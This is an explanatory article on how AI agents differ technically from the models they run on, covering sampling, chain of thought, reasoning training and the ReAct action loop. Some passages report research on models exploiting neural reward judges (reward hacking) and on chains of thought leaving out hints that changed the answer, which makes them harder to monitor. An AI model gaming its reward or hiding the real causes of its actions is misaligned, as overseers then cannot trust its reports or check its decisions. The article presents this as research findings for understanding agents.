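# How AI agents differ technically from the models they are built on

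## Models, systems and agents: what the terms mean

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and ordinary software carries it out. The result goes back to the model, which chooses again until the task ends. A customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and write to the customer. The language model itself only takes in text and outputs probabilities for the text that comes next; other programs look up the order and issue the refund. People tend to conflate models and agents in everyday speech, partly because companies sell models and finished products under similar names.

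### How a model picks a word

A model is a trained mathematical function. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, write it in the notation of a standard textbook on deep learning:

y = f(x; θ)

For a language model, x is the context, meaning all the text the model receives at one step, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Training adjusts the parameters θ, often billions of numbers, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. The output y is a list of probabilities, one for each token in a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and a vocabulary usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The function has no other inputs or outputs, so if the customer's order history is not in x, it cannot fetch that history.

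The probabilities begin as raw scores. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, work through the arithmetic for a toy support desk. The network condenses the context into a short list of numbers, h. Each token i has a learned list of its own, w_i, and a constant b_i, and its score is z_i = w_i · h + b_i, which comes out high when the two lists line up. With h = (1.0, 0.5), a token for looking up the order, whose list is (2.0, 1.0) and whose constant is zero, scores 2.5. A token for denying the request, with the list (−1.0, 0.0), scores −1. Scores like these can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a further formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

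p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that is not one of the model's trained parameters. Suppose the model has three candidate actions, refund, ask (ask the customer a question) and escalate (pass the case to a human), with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, the formula doubles each score before taking the exponential, so the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probability of refund rises to 0.87.

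| Temperature | Refund (score 2) | Ask (score 1) | Escalate (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Because of rounding, two of the rows add up to slightly more than 1.) Temperature changes the ratio between two probabilities but never their ranking. The ratio is exp((z_i − z_j)/T), so refund is about 2.7 times as likely as ask at T = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5.

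A small piece of software called the decoder then picks one of the three actions. It lays their probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. At T = 1, "refund" covers 0 to 0.67, "ask" covers 0.67 to 0.91, and "escalate" covers the rest. The decoder generates a random-looking number between 0 and 1 and picks the action whose range contains it. A draw of 0.80 gives "ask" at T = 1 but "refund" at T = 0.5, because the range for "refund" then extends to 0.87.

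A real action name usually takes several tokens, so the three-way choice is a simplification. The decoder adds each token to the context, and the function runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Once two runs differ in one token, they continue from different contexts. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of twenty tokens.

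### Stochastic and deterministic

If the support desk in the example receives the same complaint a thousand times at T = 1, it will issue roughly 665 refunds, ask 245 questions and escalate 90 cases. This process is stochastic, meaning that it can give different outputs for the same input because it draws each output from a probability distribution. A deterministic process gives the same output whenever its input and state are the same. The softmax formula is deterministic, and so is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token (here, refund) instead of drawing one at random.

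Hydari and Iqbal therefore think it imprecise to call a model inherently stochastic. Under controlled conditions, the function f gives the same probabilities every time, and the randomness comes from the decoder sampling from them. This explanation of the mechanism is right, but a user or an agent receives the sampled text, so in practice the model's output is stochastic whenever sampling is on.

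Stochastic output can still be repeatable. The random-looking numbers come from an algorithm with a starting value, the seed, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) relies on the fact that the same seed and the same probabilities always yield the same token. Users of a commercial service rarely control both. The probabilities can shift slightly between identical requests, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) attributes to the servers and the other requests they are processing. Outputs can therefore vary even at temperature zero, which normally means greedy decoding.

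The definition of deterministic includes "state" because a deterministic program can return different outputs for the same input when its state changes. For example, deterministic query software can return "shipped" for order A173 on Monday and "delivered" on Wednesday because the contents of the database have changed.

### What surrounds the model

Models are older and more common than chatbots. The spam filter in an email program may contain a model that does a single task, which is to take in a message and output the probability that it is junk. The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, has a separate category for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many products. GPT-3.5, the model in the original ChatGPT, is an example. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues,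 2026) treats the category as largely the same as what engineers call a foundation model.

The phrase "standalone model" describes a way of using a model, in which it takes one input and returns one output, without tools or a loop. Pasting in a letter and getting back a translation is one example. The same model can also run inside an agent with its parameters unchanged.

An AI system combines one or more models with an interface and other software. ChatGPT was a system from the start, with GPT-3.5 as its model, and Hacker and Holweg describe Claude as a system in which Opus 4.6 is one of the models. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 similarly distinguishes a model, a mathematical construct that generates predictions, from a system, which is engineered to generate outputs for human purposes. Strictly speaking, even someone using a model to translate a letter reaches it through a system,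 though a simple one.

Some components are hard to classify as part of the model or part of the system. Many products search a collection of documents and paste the relevant passages into the context before the model runs, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Hacker and Holweg class it as part of the system because it leaves the model's mathematical properties, such as its weights, unchanged. The same test is useful for other additions. For example, connecting a model to a payment service changes the effects its output can have but leaves the weights θ unchanged.

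An AI agent is an AI system in which a model chooses successive actions towards a goal and sees their results. Nannini and colleagues list five functional marks:

- planning, which includes breaking a goal into smaller tasks
- the use of external tools, such as databases, web browsers and other software
- carrying out intermediate steps without human approval for each one
- changing something outside the system, for instance by sending an email or making a payment
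- adjusting the plan in the light of results

They call the second of these the "critical differentiator" from a standalone language model. Their everyday example is a customer-service agent that searches a knowledge base, retrieves the order history, processes refunds and escalates what it cannot resolve. A chatbot without tools could recommend the same refund but could not issue it.

### General-purpose and agentic

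Generality and agency are easy to confuse because the most prominent agents run on general-purpose models. "General-purpose" describes how many kinds of task something can handle, while "agentic" describes whether it acts and how far it does so without direction. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades four systems from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality.

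| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has the most autonomy and the most effect on the world, but it can only drive. Chat-only ChatGPT-3.5 can handle a far wider range of tasks, but it can do nothing online or in the physical world unless a person acts on its words. Claude with tools gets the same grade as ChatGPT-3.5 for generality and a higher grade on every other scale. So a system can become more agentic without becoming more general, and a narrow system can be highly agentic. The grades are the two researchers' judgements, so a difference of one point is too small to rely on, but the contrast between the car and the chatbot is large enough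 to hold despite some error. ChatGPT-3.5 also gets a 2 for autonomy, where one might have expected a zero, and it is disputed whether agency comes in degrees at all.

### Agents before language models, and language models before agents

Computer scientists had agents long before they had the models that today's AI agents are built on. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first published in 1995), Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The definition is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, and they offer it as a tool for analysis, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Their simplest worked example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The programmer decides all of its behavior in advance with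 three rules: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if in A, move right; if in B, move left.

Chance played a small part in such designs. If the vacuum cleaner loses its location sensor, it can't tell from a clean square which way to go, and a fixed rule such as "move left" can leave it stuck at the same wall forever. If it flips a coin to choose a direction, it reaches the other square in two moves on average. Russell and Norvig consider this a useful trick for simple agents working alone, but expect a more sophisticated deterministic design to do better in most cases. The designer of the vacuum cleaner confined chance to one known step, whereas an agent built on a sampling language model makes a random draw at every token.

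Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in the survey *Intelligent agents*, gave four properties that most researchers of the time could accept: autonomy, the ability to interact with other agents, responsiveness to the environment, and initiative in pursuing goals. They acknowledged that no single definition was generally accepted. Some of their examples resemble current agents. A "softbot" operated in a software environment, using operating-system commands as sensors to list files and as effectors to move or compress them. In an imagined scene, a digital assistant learns from an email that a conference has accepted its user's paper and starts looking into travel without being asked. The agents of the period lacked breadth, because programmers had to write the rules for choosing actions separately for each task. AlphaGo, a later system, learned how to play from professional games and self-play,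 but its skill was limited to Go.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. Its developers tested it on translation, question answering, unscrambling words and three-digit arithmetic without retraining it for any of them. They described each task only in text, with at most a few examples. GPT-3 did well on many tests and poorly on some. It could handle a wide range of tasks, but only by generating text. If asked to refund a customer, a model of this kind can write a message confirming the refund but cannot issue it.

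### A stochastic part joined to a deterministic part

Present-day agents combine the two lines of work by keeping the older agent's cycle of perceiving and acting but replacing its hand-written rules with a general text generator. *Agentic Software* (2026) reduces these agents to two alternating steps. The model uses the current state and the contents of memory to produce an action, and the software then executes that action, which yields the next state. The logic of the first step is "generated at runtime", whereas the vacuum cleaner's was written into its program in advance.

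Hacker, a law scholar at European University Viadrina, and Holweg, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, base their account of agents on the same division. They argue that agentic AI combines stochastic and deterministic components. The stochastic component is the general-purpose model, which interprets the request and proposes a "next best action", usually after writing out intermediate reasoning. The proposal is stochastic because a language model produces it, and it has that model's limits. The other component carries out the proposal by connecting to other software or agents, often through open standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another. They call this component "generally deterministic" because requests between programs have to follow standard formats.

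On a support desk, random sampling from the model determines whether a complaint leads to a refund, a question or an escalation. Once the model has output "refund" and an order number in the right format, the payment software handles the request like any other, and it does the same thing every time for the same account in the same state.

The argument from formats is sound, but it covers only the form of a request. The reply depends on the state of the world. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, changing web pages and services that time out among the sources of variation in agents, apart from any sampling. With A2A, the program at the far end may contain a language model, so a message in a fixed format can carry content sampled from that model. The word "generally" is therefore an important qualification in the phrase. A format check also doesn't test whether the choice was a good one. A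 well-formed request to refund the wrong order can pass the check, and the payment software will then execute it as it would the right one.

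## Chain of thought: how models came to reason in text, 2022 to 2026

In most agents today, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it outputs an action such as a refund or an escalation. In 2022, users could get a model to do this by wording the prompt in a certain way. Since 2024, companies have trained models to write long chains of thought.

### Why writing the steps down helps

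Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer received a parcel on March 20 and asks for a refund on April 15. If the model has to answer at once, a single run of the function f must turn the two dates and the rule into a probability for "yes". That run involves roughly the same amount of computation however hard the question is, because the network has a fixed set of parameters and applies them in a fixed order. A model that writes out its working could instead produce this:

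*From March 20 to March 31 is 11 days. April 15 adds 15 more, which makes 26. 26 is less than 30, so the customer is in time.*

The decoder adds each token to the context before the next run. By the time the model produces "26", the numbers 11 and 15 are already in its input, and only a small addition remains. The passage is about forty tokens long, so the network runs about forty times instead of once. This gives the model more computation and a place to keep partial results. Mistakes stay in the context too, so if the model writes 16 instead of 11, the later steps will use the 16.

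### The prompting experiments of 2022

Earlier teams had trained models on worked solutions. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models would write such steps with no extra training. The Google team placed eight solved word problems in front of each new question. The standard version gave only the answer to each problem, while the chain-of-thought version put a few sentences of working before the answer. One test question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the standard examples, but after the worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

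The researchers tried this on five families of models, with up to 540 billion parameters, and on five collections of arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model and the largest version of Google's PaLM. On problems that take a single step, the gain was very small or negative. Models far below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than when they answered directly. Since 2022, models of that size have learned to reason well in text.

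Three control experiments tested why the method works. In the first, the examples contained only an equation before the answer, which helped with one-step and two-step problems but did little on GSM8K. In the second, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation would have been. The dots let the network run more times before answering but gave it no partial results to read back, and accuracy stayed close to that of direct answers. Extra computation alone was therefore not enough, at least for models not trained to use the dots. In the third, the reasoning came after the answer, and accuracy again stayed close to the baseline, so the reasoning helped only when it came first.

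Wei and colleagues also checked a sample of the reasoning by hand. Of 50 chains that ended in a correct answer, 48 were sound and two reached it by coincidence. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost right, with only a minor mistake such as a calculation error, and the rest had major errors of understanding or coherence. They left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

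### Training models to reason

Prompting can only draw out what a model already does. Developers then began rewarding models for reasoning that ends in correct answers. OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. OpenAI's models in this series do not show users their full reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's training method.

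The method is reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. DeepSeek applied it first to an experimental version, R1-Zero, which saw no human examples of reasoning at this stage. Training went as follows:

1. The model received a question with a checkable answer and produced 16 responses, sampled at temperature 1. A template told it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.
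2. A program scored each response. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against tests. A separate reward, with equal weight, was for using the tags correctly.
3. The software compared each response with the other 15 to the same question.
4. It adjusted the parameters to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely, then moved on to new questions.

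The comparison in step 3 gives each response an "advantage", where r_i is the reward of response i:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose all 16 responses use the tags correctly but only four have the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every response scores the same as the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

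For step 4, let ρ_i be the probability of response i under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Training maximizes the average over the 16 responses of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i

When the advantage is positive, the first part grows as the response becomes more likely, but only until ρ_i reaches 1 + ε. This clipping removes the incentive to change the model further based on one batch. D_i measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The advantage applies to the whole response, so if faulty reasoning reaches a correct answer by luck, training reinforces that reasoning too.

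DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several samples raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as the model began to check its work and change its approach. From one point in training, it used the word "wait" far more often. DeepSeek had not taught the model any of this. Responses with these habits were presumably right more often, so training reinforced them.

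DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for its answer and its use of the tags, but did not check the reasoning between them. It avoided using a second neural network as a judge because models tend to learn to exploit such judges, which is known as reward hacking. One result of leaving the reasoning unchecked was that it was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

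### From reasoning to the next best action

The same mechanism produces an action if the text ends in a command instead of an answer. Wei and colleagues had already tried this with instructions for a robot. In their example, a user asks the model to bring something that isn't a fruit. The model writes that the user wants something to eat and that an energy bar is not a fruit, then writes a plan: find(energy bar), pick(energy bar), find(user), put(energy bar), done(). In current agents, the "next best action" that Hacker and Holweg describe usually comes from ReAct, a pattern that alternates reasoning and acting.

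Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, write one such step as two formulas:

r ~ M(φ(x))
a = ψ(r)

Here x is the current state of the task, φ is a template that turns it into a prompt, M is the model and r is its response. ψ is ordinary software that extracts the action a from the response. The sign ~ means "sampled from", and the equals sign marks a deterministic operation. Every random choice happens in the first line, but the action is also random because it is extracted from r.

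Reasoning adds a stage to that sampling, because the model samples the chain of thought c before the action. The probability of an action is a sum over all the chains that could have come before it:

p(a | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

In the late-March parcel example, suppose the model correctly counts 26 days in 80% of sampled chains and miscounts 31 in the other 20%. It issues the refund with probability 0.99 after a correct count and 0.01 after a miscount. The overall refund probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.79. Each chain almost completely determines the action that follows, and anyone reading just one would see a confident argument. Yet about one run in five denies a refund that the customer is owed. Better reasoning makes correct chains more common, but the action is still sampled from a distribution. The "best" in "next best action" therefore describes what the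 model is supposed to find and doesn't guarantee that it has found it.

### The dispute over limits

Hacker and Holweg go further, writing that because agents depend on chains of thought, "the fundamental and well-documented limits to reasoning still apply". They cite, among other works, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The team could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and used simulators to check every move. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

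"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the hardest ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm.

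Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by the model Claude Opus. In one puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so models had scored zero on impossible tasks. Lawsen also argued that long answers run into output limits, since a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution would take some 330,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

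Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted their revised analysis to fewer than six pairs. The output limit is a weaker explanation for the failures on Tower of Hanoi. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the models typically made their first mistake at around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut long answers short, but that doesn't explain why they made wrong moves. Random sampling doesn't explain the result either. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks with sampling off, but with sampling on it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

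A replication supported parts of each side's case. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, which kept each answer short. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the length of a solution was a poor guide to its difficulty. The model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

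Meyerson and colleagues then solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, a task of 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call to the model received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and had to supply only the next move and the resulting position. Software discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and the required lead is k, their simplified formula for the chance of choosing the right move is

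1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the whole task without error. Without voting, the chance of making a million correct moves would be practically zero. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was not quite true, as one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers supplied the strategy, so they tested only whether the system could carry out a plan. Shojaee and colleagues had tested the same ability when they put the algorithm in the prompt. A system built around a model may therefore be able to complete a task that the model cannot complete in one long response.

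A model that fails at long puzzles can still be good at devising solutions, which is a different task from carrying them out. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed on puzzles with eight or nine disks, but it scored 79.8% on the mathematics benchmark where R1-Zero had reached 77.9%, as Nature Asia reported. Shojaee and colleagues were wary of such scores because the models they tested did worse on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, while people did better in 2025. Some of the 2024 problems may therefore have been in the training data.

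Even with that caveat, failure on an eight-disk puzzle is poor evidence of a general limit on reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues were more cautious than Hacker and Holweg, writing that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers" and that puzzles represent only a small part of reasoning. Their measurements still describe certain models in 2025, but "fundamental" is too strong a word for the limits in that experiment. A more modest claim about reliability is easier to defend, which is that an agent can still make simple mistakes while using a model that solves much harder problems. A mathematician can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that passes the check, whereas an agent on a support desk may issue the refund on its first attempt. Hacker and Holweg's point that actions are stochastic does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

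### Whether the text reveals what drove the answer

A chain of thought looks like an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call it faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. They cannot easily read that process from the network's parameters, so they usually change something in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions the effect on the answer.

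Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, with and without a hint. One of the six kinds of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. If the hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average and R1 in 39%, according to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a post about the study. So in most cases, the chain of thought left out something that had changed the answer. The rates fell to 20% and 29% for potentially harmful prompts, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, and they were also lower for harder questions.

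An important limitation of the tests, acknowledged in the post, is that the models did not need written reasoning to answer these questions. A model can pick A because of a hint without writing anything down. If a task is too hard to do in one run, more of the process has to pass through the text, where a monitor has a better chance of seeing it. The multiple-choice results may therefore overstate how much is missing from the reasoning on long tasks.

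The percentages may not carry over to other tests. *Lie to Me*, a study published in March 2026, reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. In one earlier experiment it describes, three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the researchers used only one kind of hint. The study also discusses work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", which varies sharply between model families. A chain of thought can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor.

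Models also reason unfaithfully without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports this with ordinary yes-or-no questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others in this study, but were not entirely faithful.

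The timing of the text also matters, as Wei and colleagues showed with a control experiment that placed the working after the answer. Reasoning written before an action is part of the input from which the model produces that action, so it can be a partial cause. An explanation requested afterwards cannot have influenced the action. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal paper, notes that a model asked to explain its reasoning will produce a plausible explanation. For an investigator, that explanation is new output and weaker evidence than the text written at the time.

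Suppose a support agent refunds a customer who mentioned being a journalist, and its chain of thought refers only to the 26 days since delivery. The count may be correct and the refund justified, but the operator can't tell from the text whether the customer's profession made a difference. To find out, the operator could run the request many times with and without the mention and compare how often the agent issues a refund. A single pair of runs would not be enough, because the outcome can change by chance. To repeat the test later, the operator needs the full context, the model version and the sampling settings as well as the reasoning. A log kept for an audit or to meet a legal duty should include all of these, with the chain of thought as one piece of evidence about why the agent acted.

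## The action loop: how models came to choose their own next step, 2022 to 2026

In the returns example, the model could count the days since delivery only because both dates were already in its context. On a real support desk, the delivery date is in a database, and the model cannot work it out by reasoning. An action loop lets the model look it up. The model writes a request, software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text.

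### ReAct

Most current loops follow a pattern from a team at Princeton and Google. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, treated reasoning as one more kind of action. At step t, an agent has a context c_t, which contains everything it has observed and done so far, and picks an action from a set A, such as searching or clicking. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside the system and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context:

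c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought)

An action from A does reach the environment, and the resulting observation goes into the context too.

The main experiments used the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model without extra training. The researchers put a few handwritten examples of thoughts, actions and observations in the prompt, and the model continued in the same format. For questions of fact, it had three commands: search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. One test, HotpotQA, has questions that draw on two or more articles. In another, FEVER, the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it.

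| Method | HotpotQA (% correct) | FEVER (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |

ReAct did best on FEVER but slightly worse than chain of thought alone on HotpotQA. To find out why, the researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs of each method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought. Some of these runs repeated the same thoughts and actions, which the researchers suspected was a side effect of greedy decoding. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, taking the most common answer from 21 sampled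 chains of thought.

The loop made more difference in tasks that consist of acting. ALFWorld is a text game set in a household, where a player might have to find a pepper shaker and put it in a drawer. ReAct completed 71% of 134 games with the best of six prompts, compared with 45% at best when the thoughts were removed from the same examples. On WebShop, a simulated store with over a million products, ReAct bought a fully suitable item 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for expert humans.

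*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. Its experiments, which included ALFWorld, traced the performance to how closely the prompt's examples resembled the task, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions. Small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, hurt performance. This is a good reason to distrust the 2022 scores as evidence about planning. It matters less for the loop itself, because a model still needs a way to get facts missing from its context, and developers now train models to reason and use tools instead of relying on a few examples. The format has also lasted, and all six agents in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) ran in a ReAct loop.

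### The autonomous agents of 2023

Yao and colleagues gave their models narrow tasks and a short list of commands. On March 30, 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop on any goal a user typed in. According to *DANA* (2024), AutoGPT wrote a list of tasks and worked through them, splitting any it could not finish into smaller ones. It could search the web, edit files, and write and run Python code. Within weeks, it became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

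AutoGPT turned out to have few practical uses. It often got stuck in loops, and *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) adds that it could not tell when it was stuck or had wandered off the task. Other agents had similar trouble. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), more than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop, and agents sometimes failed by shutting down the process they were running in. *DANA* concludes that AutoGPT suited only tasks that were slightly too tedious for a person but not complex enough to get it stuck.

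Memory and cost were part of the problem. The model retains nothing between calls, so each call has to repeat the history. Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 tokens of context and adds 500 at every step. The cheapest version of GPT-4 accepted about 8,000 tokens, so the context would be full after 14 steps. By then the model would have processed 59,500 tokens of input, which cost about $1.80 at the 2023 price of three cents per thousand. After that, the program would have to leave out older text, which might include the record of what the agent had already tried, and the agent would then be likely to try the same thing again.

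The models were also less capable. In the original results on WebArena, a set of tasks on working websites, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks and humans completed 78.24%, as cited in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research. Longer contexts, reasoning training and training in tool use have since made the same basic loop far more useful. Companies added parts of the loop to existing products one at a time. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview from France's data protection authority, dates ChatGPT's web browsing to March 2023, its memory to February 2024 and its connection to outside applications through MCP to June 2025.

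### The loop in six lines

A working agent can be a short program. In the version below, the history starts with the customer's message, and the six lines repeat until the last line ends the run.

```
1. context = instructions + tool descriptions + history
      deterministic
2. output = model(context)
      STOCHASTIC
3. action = parse(output)
      deterministic
4. result = execute(action) if permitted, otherwise "refused"
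      deterministic, given the state of the outside world
5. history = history + output + result
      deterministic
6. stop if action is "finish", or steps = 20, or cost > 1 euro
      deterministic
```

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* writes the central lines as formulas:

(τ_t, a_t) ~ π_θ(· | h_t)
o_t = T(a_t)

Here h_t is the history at step t, π_θ is the model with its parameters θ, τ_t is the thought and a_t is the action. T is the environment, which returns the observation o_t. As before, ~ means "sampled from". For line 5, *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies* (2025) notes that the original ReAct loop only concatenates thoughts and observations, adding the new text after the old.

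Only line 2 makes a random draw (assuming sampling is on), but the draw affects every line after it. Some designs add randomness to other lines. If a second model summarizes a long history for line 1, the context itself becomes random, and a tool in line 4 may contain a language model.

### A refund on a 60-euro order

On March 24, a customer writes that the lamp in order B208 arrived with a cracked base and asks for the money back. The shop has given its agent tools for reading orders, policies and delivery records, issuing refunds and writing to customers. A run might go like this:

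| Step | Action the model chooses | Result the software adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order B208 | One lamp, €60, card payment |
| 2 | Read the policy on damaged goods | Full refund if the customer reports damage within 14 days of delivery; no need to return items under €100 |
| 3 | Check the delivery record | Delivered March 20; courier noted a dented box |
| 4 | Refund €60 on order B208 | Refund accepted |
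| 5 | Finish with a message to the customer | Message sent; run ends |

Before step 4, the model writes a thought noting that the customer reported the damage four days after delivery, that the policy allows 14 days, and that the dented box fits the complaint. The 14-day rule comes from step 2, and the delivery date and the dented box come from step 3. The customer never mentioned a price, so the amount in the refund request comes from step 1. No programmer set the order of these steps. The model could have checked the delivery first, or skipped that check and asked for a photograph.

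Without tools or a loop, the same model given the same message has only the customer's two sentences to work with. It cannot look up the price, the delivery date or the shop's policy. A good answer would explain how such claims usually work and suggest sending the seller a photograph, and a bad one would say that the refund is on its way, but neither would issue a refund. The agent used the same model but called it five times instead of once, and software acted on each output.

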